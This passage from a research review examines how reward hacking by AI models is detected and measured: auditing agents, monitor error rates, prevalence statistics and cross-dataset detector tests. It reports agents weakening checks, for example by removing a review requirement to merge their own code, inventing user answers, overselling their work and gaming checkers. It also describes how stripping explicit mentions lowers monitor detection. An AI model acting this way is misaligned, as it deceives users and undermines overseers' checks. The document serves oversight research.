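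Some bonuses took much longer to exploit than others. Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, which is above 1 if the rewarded feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones. The two self-praise bonuses had ratios of about 0.55, and their exploitation began after more than 450 steps. Three bonuses with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 began to be exploited within 116 steps. Six runs can only suggest a pattern, but if it holds, the exploits that spread earliest would be those that most often accompany good work, which would be a problem for auditors.

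### Deciding when exploitation began

Wang and colleagues tracked two measures to date the onset. The reward gap is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score. Because each bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earned the bonus. Shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring responses that match a text pattern for the rewarded feature. The researchers smoothed both measures and tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences from 15% to 30%. For each combination, they found the earliest step at which both measures reached their thresholds. The most common of the 12 steps is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

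Neither measure requires the clean score to fall, so the reference marks when the shortcut became common, which may be before any loss of quality. Focusing on high-scoring responses also makes the shortcut easier to find. To enter that group, a response needs a training reward of at least 0.99, which requires a clean score of 0.99 without the bonus but only 0.49 with it. Auditors of a real training run could use the same effect by starting with the highest-scoring outputs.

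Five of the authors then labelled the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses from before, around and after the onset, without knowing which were which. All five agreed on 85 responses, and only one response was labelled absent by one author and dominant by another. This is good evidence that people can apply the labels consistently once they know which shortcut to look for. The paper does not compare the labels with the onset dates, so the audit doesn't confirm those dates.

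### How the auditing agent searches

Wang and colleagues built an agent to find the onset from information a developer would normally have: the training step, the prompt and rubric, the response and its total score. The agent does not see the clean score or the bonus. It can read responses, calculate statistics, run its own programs and record its hypotheses.

The agent begins by comparing responses from early and late in training. It treats any change, such as a new closing phrase, as a candidate shortcut and measures its frequency at widely spaced checkpoints. It then looks more closely at the interval in which the frequency rises, and reads high-scoring responses there to check that the pattern is real. If no candidate passes these checks, the agent is supposed to finish without raising an alarm.

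The table compares the agent with two alternatives that use the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is a general coding agent with access to the same files. The other is a fixed monitor that reads three responses, including the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Task and bonus | Reference onset (range) | Auditing agent | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
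| Health, friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The auditing agent's estimates fell inside the reference range in four runs and were 5 or 6 steps outside it in the other two. Its largest error, 82 steps, was in the fixed-format run, where the shortcut spread so gradually that the range is 142 steps wide. The fixed monitor missed all three health runs, whether or not the researchers also gave it the scores. A friendly closing is unremarkable on its own, so a monitor that judges each checkpoint separately is unlikely to flag it.

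The agent also costs little to run, at about 5 cents per run. But the test favoured it, because its tools include checks for known kinds of shortcut and the people who built them also chose the bonuses. More importantly, all six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't give a false alarm rate. Testing the agent on the two settings in which the model never exploited the bonus could have provided one.

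The agent was better at identifying when a shortcut began than at describing what it was. In the health run that rewarded a friendly tone, it attributed the change to padding with "meta-commentary". With a different language model, it identified the start of the shortcut in the health self-praise run to within one step but called the shortcut a format template. A developer who acted on that description would fix the wrong part of the judge, so someone still has to read the responses.

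### Three successes and a failure

Wang and colleagues describe four searches in detail. In the health run that rewarded particular words, the agent sampled responses throughout training and found closings that invited the user to "feel free" to ask more. It measured how often these closings appeared, scanned the steps around the point where they became more frequent, and chose step 91, which matched the reference onset. In the corresponding instruction run, it identified words related to "empower" and found that they were increasingly associated with high scores. It chose step 115, one step before the reference onset.

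The self-praise run on the instruction task was harder to analyse by counting words, because the model praised its own answers in many different ways. The agent relied more on reading high-scoring responses and refining its description of the pattern. It chose step 480, two steps after the reference.

These searches show the method at its best. Over repeated searches of the instruction run with "empower", the same version of the agent gave an average onset of 157, within the reference range but 41 steps after the reference onset.

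The fourth search used another language model on the same run. The agent recognised the exploitation in the final responses but had read little besides the first and last checkpoints. It reported the onset as step 631, the end of training, when the shortcut was most obvious; the reference onset was step 116. Experiments that limited the number of tool calls produced similar errors. Several estimates moved from the end of training towards the true onset as the agent was allowed to look at more checkpoints.

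### A workflow for human auditors

From these cases, Wang and colleagues derive a procedure that people could follow without the agent:

1. Identify a candidate shortcut by reading responses from different stages of training, not only the latest high-scoring ones.
2. Measure its frequency at a few widely spaced checkpoints.
3. Find the interval in which the frequency rises.
4. Review the checkpoints around that interval more closely.

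They recommend that a report of an onset include evidence that the shortcut was absent or weak at first, then rose sharply, and then persisted in later responses while still earning a high reward.

Comparing checkpoints makes good use of scarce reviews if the shortcut leaves a recognisable trace, such as a phrase. Once an expert has identified the phrase, a computer can count it in every response, and the expert only has to check a sample of the matches. An early baseline is essential because some honest responses also contain the phrase. Dating the onset takes more work if people must judge each response, as with varied forms of self-praise. If reviewers find the shortcut in 10 of 50 responses at one checkpoint, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. A few dozen reviews per checkpoint can therefore reveal a large rise but cannot date it precisely.

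Like an anomaly score, the procedure could miss an exploit that was already common before training or flag a real improvement as an exploit. In these experiments, the researchers knew the feature was irrelevant because they had chosen it.

An auditor who suspects a shortcut could borrow from the stress test by deleting that feature from a sample of responses and scoring them again. In the health run, removing a "feel free" closing that earned the bonus would lower the response's score by 0.5 points without changing any medical advice. Neither study reports testing this combination. A lower score alone wouldn't show that the feature is a shortcut, because removing a heading that helps the reader can also lower the score. A person has to decide whether the deleted feature served the task, but one decision could apply to thousands of responses that share the feature.

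## Estimating how often exploitation occurs: a study of 8,600 coding transcripts

Stress tests and checkpoint comparisons help an auditor decide whether particular outputs exploit a judge. A developer checking whether a fix worked also needs the prevalence, which is the share of all outputs that exploit the judge. Counting a detector's flags gives a biased estimate because some flags are false and the detector misses some exploits.

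Counting complaints is a worse way to estimate how often exploitation occurs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents that users posted online, and its language-model classifier labeled 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking. That 6% is a share of complaints, and it can't be converted into a rate across all sessions because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported. To estimate prevalence, researchers need a defined collection of outputs and a verdict on each one, or on a random sample.

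### The sessions and the judge

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, starts from such a collection. Transluce, a research organisation, gathered about 8,600 transcripts of people using coding agents for real work. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from the organisation's own use of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 acted as the judge and looked for two behaviours:

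- Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports.
- Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

For monitor evasion, the judge had to find a check (such as a test suite or a required review), confirm that it applied to the work, identify an act that weakened it, and rule out explicit permission from the user. In one transcript, a repository required a reviewer's approval before anyone could merge code into its main branch. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own code, and then put the requirement back. In an overselling case, a broken tool for questioning the user returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them as the user's decisions.

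These categories are broader than exploitation. Ordinary use has no training score, but test results and the user's approval play a similar role, so an agent that deletes a failing test to get a pass is exploiting a proxy. But an agent that openly skips a required review because the change is small counts as evading a monitor, even if no measured score improves.

The judge called a case severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

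| Collection | Behaviour | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Internal | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Internal | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The study's headline figure is that severe cases of each behaviour occur in around 2% of sessions, but this is true only of SWE-chat. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour.

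Even the SWE-chat figures describe a narrow group. Claude Opus 4.6 produced almost four-fifths of those sessions. A single user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. Transluce suggests this may be because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.9%. A standard 95% interval around 1.9% runs from about 1.5% to 2.3%, but it assumes the sessions are independent, so it is too narrow for predicting the rate among other users.

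The rate also depends on the denominator, which here includes many sessions with no test or review for the agent to evade. If only half of the SWE-chat sessions had such a check, the rate of monitor evasion among those would be about 29%, rather than 15%. Both rates are valid, but comparing one team's 15% with another's 29% would mislead a developer if the teams used different denominators.

### What people checked

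The researchers had a language model draft the rubrics, then edited them by hand. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had rated severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of transcripts they had labelled themselves. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol generate an argument against each severe verdict, reviewed the disagreements, and revised the rubrics again.

Most of this work targeted false alarms among the severe cases. Transluce reports no true or false positive rate for the judge, and no separate audit of the sessions the judge passed. The 100 random sessions can't make up for these omissions, since at the published rates they would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour.

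The judge probably missed some cases. Transluce found that lying by omission was hard to catch because the judge had to check an entire transcript to establish that something was absent. The rubrics also required strong evidence for a severe verdict and resolved unknowns in the agent's favour, so the severe rates are more likely to be too low than too high. Similarly, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found far more hacks by reading every run than by reading only the high-scoring ones.

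The published rates limit how many false alarms the judge could have raised, because false flags can't outnumber all flags. The judge flagged 0.7% of the internal sessions for monitor evasion, so at most 0.7% of them received a false flag. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 14.7% for SWE-chat, which is too high to be very useful. The low ceiling for the internal sessions may not apply to other sessions, because a session full of tests and review rules gives the judge more opportunities to misread something.

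### The same monitor on different models

How much a monitor's mistakes matter depends on how common exploitation is. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model risks, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, 2026), in which reward hacking rates differ widely between models. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 test scenarios. It is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the tracker, gives 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

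Suppose a team collects 10,000 transcripts from each model, that exploitation is as common in them as in Gray Swan's tests, and that the team's monitor has a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 5%, the rates METR measured on MALT. The monitor's precision is then

precision = 0.87π / (0.87π + 0.05(1 − π))

where π is the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Exploitative transcripts | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
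|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80 | 70 | 496 | 12% |
| 8.0% | 800 | 696 | 460 | 60% |
| 50.9% | 5,090 | 4,428 | 246 | 95% |

The monitor is equally accurate in each row, but reviewers would have to read about eight flagged transcripts to find one exploit by GPT-6.2 Astra, while nearly every flag on Grok 4.7 would be correct. A team therefore can't use the monitor's precision on one model to estimate what share of flags are correct on another.

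The flagged share also understates the gap between the models. The monitor would flag 5.7% of the transcripts from GPT-6.2 Astra, seven times the true rate, and 46.7% of those from Grok 4.7, slightly below the true rate. With these error rates, the flagged share is too high when the true rate is under about 28% and too low above that. A developer who cut exploitation from 4% to 1% would see the flagged share fall only from 8.3% to 5.8%, and might conclude that the fix had barely worked.

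Gray Swan's rates come from test scenarios and do not estimate how often the models cheat in ordinary use. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Each model's rate is an average that gives all 25 scenarios equal weight, however often such situations arise in practice. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 0.8%.

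Rates for one model can vary just as widely between collections. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. In SWE-chat, the judge flagged the same model for monitor evasion in 16.0% of sessions. These rates measure different behaviours, so they aren't directly comparable, but neither could have been predicted from the other. MIRI also cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts at software problems by Claude Opus 4.8. A language model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. The share of all attempts could be considerably lower, because that figure covers only successes.

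### Correcting the flagged share

If a team knows its monitor's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence. Let q be the flagged share, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The monitor flags a share t of the exploitative outputs and a share f of the honest ones, so

q = tπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. If the monitor flags 8% of outputs, t is 87% and f is 5%, the estimated prevalence is 0.03 / 0.82, or about 3.7%.

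The prevalence estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If f is 7%, the estimate is 0.01 / 0.80, or 1.25%. At 8% it is zero, and at 9% it is negative, which means that the error rates are wrong for this collection or that chance has distorted one of the figures. The true positive rate matters much less here. Lowering t to 80% gives an estimate of 4.0%, and raising it to 94% gives 3.4%.

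A team looking for rare exploitation therefore needs an accurate false positive rate, and measuring one takes many honest transcripts. With the 1,014 that METR had reviewed, a measured rate of 5% has a 95% interval of roughly 3.7% to 6.3%. In this example, those limits correspond to prevalences of 5.2% and 2.1%, respectively. The interval covers only sampling error. METR mostly reviewed Claude models, and on agents unlike them the false positive rate could easily differ by 2 points, the same change that reduced the estimated prevalence from 3.7% to 1.25%.

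The same calculation shows how uncertain the severe rates in SWE-chat are. The judge labeled 1.9% of sessions severe for monitor evasion. If it caught 87% of the severe sessions and wrongly labeled 1% of the others severe, the true rate is about 1.0%. If it caught only half and wrongly labeled 0.1% of the others severe, the true rate is about 3.6%. The second possibility better fits the judge's cautious labeling, but Transluce published no error rates that would rule out the first.

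### Adding a random audit

A team can avoid borrowing error rates from another dataset by having experts review a random sample of its own outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general way to combine such a sample with machine verdicts in 2023, and called it prediction-powered inference (PPI). For prevalence, the estimate is

flagged share of all outputs + average of (expert's verdict − monitor's flag) in the audit

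Both the verdict and the flag are 1 for exploitative and 0 for honest. A false flag therefore contributes −1 to the average, a miss contributes +1, and a case where the two agree contributes 0.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor has flagged 800 of 10,000 outputs, and experts have reviewed 200 chosen at random from all 10,000.

| | Exploitative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 9 | 16 |
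| Not flagged | 2 | 182 | 184 |
| Total | 9 | 191 | 200 |

The monitor flagged 8% of the transcripts. Experts audited 200 of them and found two misses and nine false flags, so the correction is (2 − 9) / 200, or −3.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 4.5%. If the experts are right and the sample is random, this method has no systematic error, however inaccurate the monitor is.

A bad monitor does make the estimate less precise, though. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is

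√[ (variance of the flags) / 10,000 + (variance of the differences) / 200 ]

The flags have a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The differences average −0.035 and their squares average 11/200, so their variance is 0.055 − 0.0012 = 0.0538. The standard error is about 0.017, or 1.7 points. The audit alone also gives an estimate of 4.5% (9 of 200), but its standard error is √(0.045 × 0.955 / 200), or 1.5 points, so adding 10,000 machine verdicts made the estimate less precise.

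The reason is that PPI uses the audit to measure how common the monitor's mistakes are, rather than how common exploits are, and the audit found 11 mistakes but only 9 exploits. PPI helps only when mistakes are rarer than exploits. Since missed exploits count towards both totals, this happens, to a close approximation, when the monitor raises more correct flags than false ones, so that its precision is above 50%. In this audit, only 7 of 16 flags were correct. With METR's error rates, precision reaches 50% at a prevalence of about 5.4%, so plain PPI would be counterproductive for a model that exploits less often than that, as most developers hope theirs will.

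A better monitor makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose it flags 450 of the 10,000 outputs, and the audit finds one false flag and one miss. The estimate is still 4.5%, but the standard error falls to about 0.7 percentage points. An audit without the monitor would need almost 800 reviews to be as precise.

### Getting more out of 200 reviews

The first monitor is still informative, since 44% of the outputs it flagged were exploitative, compared with 1% of those it passed. The team can use it by giving it less weight or choosing the reviews differently. The table compares the standard errors, using the audit counts above.

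| Way of using 200 reviews | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Error-correction formula, with t and f from the audit | 2.2 |
| PPI | 1.7 |
| Random audit alone | 1.5 |
| Tuned PPI | 1.2 |
| Audit of 60 flagged and 140 unflagged outputs | 1.0 |

The last method, the error-correction formula, again gives 4.5% with the audit's values of t = 7/9 and f = 9/191. But it uses the audit only to measure the monitor's error rates and ignores the audit's direct evidence of prevalence. The formula makes more sense when a team already has reliable estimates of the monitor's error rates from a large, comparable set of reviews.

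Tuned PPI, or PPI++, is a later version from some of the same researchers. It adds a weight λ:

estimate = exploitative share of the audit + λ × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the audit)

Setting λ to 0 gives the audit alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight depends on how closely the flags track the experts' verdicts, and in this example it is about 0.42. Suppose the random sample had contained 20 flagged outputs instead of 16, or 10% instead of 8%. It would probably contain too many exploits as well, so the method would subtract 0.42 × 2, or about 0.8 percentage points, from the audit's figure. With a well-chosen weight and a large enough audit, the tuned version does no worse than the audit alone. However, nine exploits are few for estimating the weight, and a team with a poor monitor is unlikely to gain much over the audit alone.

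A stratified audit improves on this by deciding in advance how many flagged and unflagged outputs to review. A random sample of 200 includes only about 16 flagged outputs, although those are the ones whose status is most uncertain. Statisticians get the smallest standard error by sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the verdicts within it. Here that means about 60 flagged outputs and 140 unflagged ones. The team then weights each group's rate by the group's true size:

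0.08 × 43.75% + 0.92 × 1.09% = 3.5% + 1.0% = 4.5%

A simple random audit would need about 470 reviews for the same precision. Reviewing 100 transcripts from each group would work almost as well as the exact split.

If 1.09% of the unflagged outputs are exploitative, there is about a 22% chance that reviewing 140 of them will find none. The prevalence estimate would then fall to about 3.5%, and the usual formula would give far too small a standard error because it would count the unflagged group as having no exploitation. An auditor who finds no exploitative outputs in this group should instead report an upper limit on its exploitation rate. After 140 clean reviews, that limit is about 2.1%, which would add nearly 2 points to the overall prevalence.

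The coding-session study would suit this design. For monitor evasion in SWE-chat, the judge sorted the sessions into about 95 with severe cases, 640 with milder ones and 4,260 with none. It also marked close decisions as "tough calls", which could form another group. Human ratings would probably be most useful for the tough calls and the milder cases.

Reviewers would still need to read a substantial sample of the 4,260 sessions that the judge passed. Suppose they read 200 and found three severe cases. That would imply about 64 severe cases in the group and add 1.3 points to a published rate of 1.9%. They would also have to spread the sample over many users, because they would learn less about other users' sessions from 41 sessions by one user than from 41 by different users.

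Teams rarely know before they start how many reviews they need, so they may want to keep checking the interval and stop once it looks narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee under repeated checking. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* presents a method designed to keep its guarantee whenever the auditors stop. Auditors can also change which outputs they are most likely to review as results come in, as long as they record each output's chance of selection and draw outputs at random according to those chances.

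### When the reviewers are wrong

All of these estimates assume that the expert's verdict is correct. If reviewers overlook persuasive exploits, as the programming students did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, every method in the table will underestimate prevalence, and the standard errors will not reflect this bias.

The error-correction formula applies to reviewers as well as monitors. If the experts in the example catch only 80% of exploits and never flag honest outputs as exploits, the true prevalence is 4.5% / 0.8, or about 5.6%. If they catch every exploit but also flag 1% of honest outputs, it is (4.5% − 1%) / 99%, or about 3.5%. When exploitation is this rare, wrongly flagging 1% of honest outputs shifts the estimate about as much as missing a fifth of the exploits.

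A team could estimate its reviewers' error rates by having other experts recheck a random sample of the audited outputs, with more time and without seeing the first verdicts. The sample should include some outputs that the first reviewers called honest.

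## Testing detectors on data from other sources: RH-Detect

A team with few audit labels of its own may want to use a detector that others have trained and tested. The published error rates come from other people's tasks, models and reviewers, so the team needs to know how well the detector works on data unlike its training data. Quan and colleagues test this in *RH-Detect* by training detectors on some datasets and evaluating them on another.

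### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Researchers usually shuffle a collection, train a detector on most of it and test it on the rest. If the collection combines several sources, each source appears in both parts. The detector can then do well by learning the peculiarities of those sources, such as the missing reasoning in many of MALT's exploitative transcripts.

A detector can score well just by recognising which source an output came from. Suppose a collection has two sources of equal size, and 90% of outputs in one are exploitative but only 10% in the other. A detector that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 0.90 on a random split, but would do no better than chance on a third source.

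*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect in a neighbouring field, the detection of malicious prompts. A simple classifier that read a language model's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when all the datasets appeared in both training and testing. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

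Many of those datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier that recognised the dataset could infer the label. But that does not explain the whole drop. On one dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

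*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A random split is still the right test when experts label a random sample of one training run and a detector extends their labels to the rest of that run. A team that plans to use the detector on next month's run, with a new model and new tasks, needs a harder test.

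Splitting by task, as Jiang and colleagues did for HackTrace, makes the test somewhat harder because the test problems don't appear in the training data. But the training and test outputs still come from the same model, and the same procedure produced their labels. Holding out a whole source usually changes the tasks, the model and the labelling procedure at once.

This makes a low score hard to interpret, because the detector may have failed to recognise the exploits or may have learned a different definition of exploitation. A high score can also mislead. Fomin warns that the test is too easy if the held-out dataset was built much like the others, and that public datasets may not resemble the outputs a team will monitor.

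### What RH-Detect combines

RH-Detect's eleven public datasets contain 92,761 rows, most of them multiple-choice questions. Quan and colleagues kept the original labels or derived labels from the original data by fixed rules. The main evaluation uses 5,021 free-form outputs from six sources.

| Source | Contents | Outputs | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | Short tasks with a flawed metric in the instructions | 2,046 | Language-model judge |
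| Jozdien | Coding problems and literary questions | 1,605 | None |
| TRACE | Synthetic coding transcripts | 517 | Human review |
| MALT | Transcripts of real agent runs | 419 | Human review |
| Countdown-Code | Arithmetic puzzles with an editable checker | 334 | Fixed rule |
| Matonski | Computing tasks with the expected answers in a file | 100 | Language-model judge |

Only 936 of the 5,021 labels (19%) come from datasets that people reviewed. The evaluation also excludes anything longer than 32,000 tokens. This removed 153 outputs, all from MALT, which lost more than a quarter of its transcripts. A typical HackBench transcript is about eight times the limit, so the results provide little evidence about very long runs.

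Pooling the datasets also changed what a label means. Quan and colleagues counted a MALT transcript as reward hacking if it carried METR's label for sabotage, its label for hardcoded solutions or either of its reward-hacking labels. This gave them 286 transcripts before they applied the length limit. METR had found only 98 transcripts with unprompted reward hacking, so at least 188 of the 286 must show sabotage or hardcoded answers instead.

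An agent that follows an instruction to sabotage its task isn't necessarily raising any score, and by the usual definition it isn't exploiting a proxy. A monitor that didn't flag it would still be marked wrong. The monitors' prompt did list deceptive alignment and sandbagging among the behaviours to flag. Even so, a developer can't tell from the MALT result how well a monitor would find flaws in a reward.

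### Monitors without training

Quan and colleagues used six inexpensive language models as monitors and gave them all the same prompt. Each monitor estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want to flag a transcript as a possible reward hack. One monitor, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable before scoring MALT. The accuracy figures for the other five use a threshold of 50.

| Monitor | AUROC, all outputs pooled | AUROC, average over sources | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other four sources |
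|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Qwen had the best pooled AUROC, 0.962, but Gemini was ahead when every source counted equally. A pooled AUROC includes comparisons between an exploit from one source and an honest output from another, which may be easier than comparisons within a source. It also gives larger sources more weight, and School of Reward Hacks and Jozdien supply almost three-quarters of the outputs.

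The four strongest monitors lost 10.7 to 15.9 points of accuracy on MALT and TRACE, mostly because they missed more exploits. The share they caught fell by 25 to 28 points, while three of the four had no higher false positive rate than elsewhere, judging from the published figures. A lower threshold might therefore recover some of the loss, but not all of it, because AUROC also fell by 8 to 12 points.

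Quan and colleagues do not conclude that transcripts of agents using tools are harder to monitor, because MALT and TRACE also differ from the other sources in length, in the kinds of exploit they contain, and in how researchers produced and checked the examples. Human review may itself matter, since labels approved by another language model might be easier for a monitor to match. GPT-5 Nano did better on MALT and TRACE than on the other sources, so they were not harder for every monitor.

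The transcript format may also have contributed. The researchers joined the messages without marking who wrote each one, so the monitor had to infer which text was an instruction, an action by the agent or the output of a tool. This matters little for a single question and answer but could cause confusion in a long transcript. Repeating the test with the speakers marked would be cheap, since running one monitor on the full set cost less than $5.

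### Fine-tuning with one source held out

Quan and colleagues then tested whether labels from some sources help a detector on another. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six sources and tested it on the sixth. The model learned to answer YES for reward hacking and NO for honest work, and they used its probability of answering YES as the detector's score. They repeated this with each source held out in turn, with three training runs each time.

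| Held-out source | AUROC before | AUROC after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.519 | 0.124 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.747 | 0.421 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.319 | 1.150 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | 0.403 | 0.381 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.822 | 3.707 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.488 | 2.457 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.550 | 1.373 |

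The average AUROC rose by 0.036, entirely because of Jozdien, which gained 0.239. Across the other five sources, AUROC fell by about 0.005 on average. Jozdien is also the only source whose labels nobody had checked, so the one large gain was measured on the weakest labels.

School of Reward Hacks lost 0.140, possibly because more than half of the remaining training data came from Jozdien, where the exploitative and honest responses answer different prompts. A detector could learn to tell those prompts apart instead of judging the responses. That would not help on School of Reward Hacks, where most prompts have one response of each kind. The researchers did not test this explanation, although they acknowledge that their honest examples may differ from the exploits in style.

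The gain of 0.056 on MALT is encouraging but calls for some caution. The model could read only 4,096 tokens, so the researchers cut the middle out of longer transcripts, and the detector must have relied on evidence near the beginning or the end. That evidence could have been the exploit or something incidental, such as how METR had worded the task.

Log loss measures how good a detector's probabilities are. If a detector gives the correct label a probability of p, its loss on that output is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. After training, the detector had become very confident, even when it was wrong, and its average loss was 1.373, about twice what it would get by answering 50% every time.

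AUROC does not measure this overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the scores. An auditor with a modest number of labels from the new source could correct much of the overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities, which leaves the order unchanged. This would help on Matonski, where the detector already ranked outputs well, but it could not restore the detector's ability to rank outputs from School of Reward Hacks.

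The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with School of Reward Hacks held out. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a probability, and it received a higher reward the closer the probability was to the true label. AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.879. But this was a single training run and the gain was not statistically significant, so the result shows only that the large loss was avoidable.

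### A different response format

In a separate experiment, Quan and colleagues trained detectors on either free-form or multiple-choice responses and tested each detector on both.

| Training data | AUROC, free-form | AUROC, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free-form responses | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple-choice responses | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Each detector became almost perfect on the format it was trained on but fell to about chance or below on the other format, where it did worse than the untrained model. The free-form test data came from the same six sources as the training data, so a developer who saw only the 0.997 score would overestimate detection on new sources, where the same kind of training gave an average of 0.895.

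To reach 0.997, the detector must have learned to separate exploitative from non-exploitative outputs within each source, either by their behaviour or by a more superficial difference. Repeated prompts can't explain the score, because the researchers kept all copies of a prompt on the same side of the split. The mix of sources can't explain it either, because each source is roughly half exploitative, so recognising the source barely helps predict the label.

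The failure on multiple-choice questions reflects differences in content and labeling as well as format. Many of those questions test sycophancy, which does not appear in the free-form sources, and a positive label means only that the model chose the answer the question's author had marked in advance. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to present the same exploits in both formats.

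### Removing mentions of hacking

A detector may also depend on agents saying what they are doing. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Terminal Wrench* on agents that solve tasks through a computer's command line. They instructed agents on 1,860 benchmark tasks to look for ways to pass the automatic check without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 runs and a second, more thorough round, they had 331 tasks with confirmed exploits and 3,632 exploitative transcripts. Some agents replaced system programs, and others read the checker's source code to find the answers.

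They then made two more versions of each exploitative transcript. In one, a language model rewrote the agent's messages to remove explicit references to hacking but left the commands and their outputs unchanged. In the other, they deleted all the agent's messages. GPT-5.4 scored every version for suspiciousness.

Belenky and colleagues trained their small detector on the same collection. The detector converts each transcript into 128 numbers, so that transcripts with similar outcomes lie close together. A linear classifier then separates the exploits from the other transcripts.

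| Detector | Agent's messages | AUROC | Exploits caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 0.968 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | Rewritten | 0.947 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Deleted | 0.917 | 44% |
| Small detector | Rewritten | 0.947 | 83% |
| Small detector | Deleted in testing only | 0.621 | 9% |
| Small detector | Deleted in training and testing | 0.763 | 23% |

GPT-5.4's AUROC fell by only 2 points when the messages were rewritten, but the share of exploits it caught fell by 20 points. The original transcripts were unrealistically easy to classify because they still included the instruction to hack. Belenky and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words in an agent's first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on the original transcripts, the same as GPT-5.4.

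The rewriting was also incomplete. In 34.3% of the rewritten transcripts, a language model found that the agent still referred to its assignment, for example by calling itself an authorised red-team agent. Belenky and colleagues dropped these transcripts before training.

On the same 442 transcripts, their detector caught 91% of exploits at a 5% false positive rate and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. But their detector had trained on thousands of transcripts from this collection, while GPT-5.4 had only a prompt. The training and test transcripts shared no tasks but came from the same three agent models, and the researchers did not test the detector on any other source.

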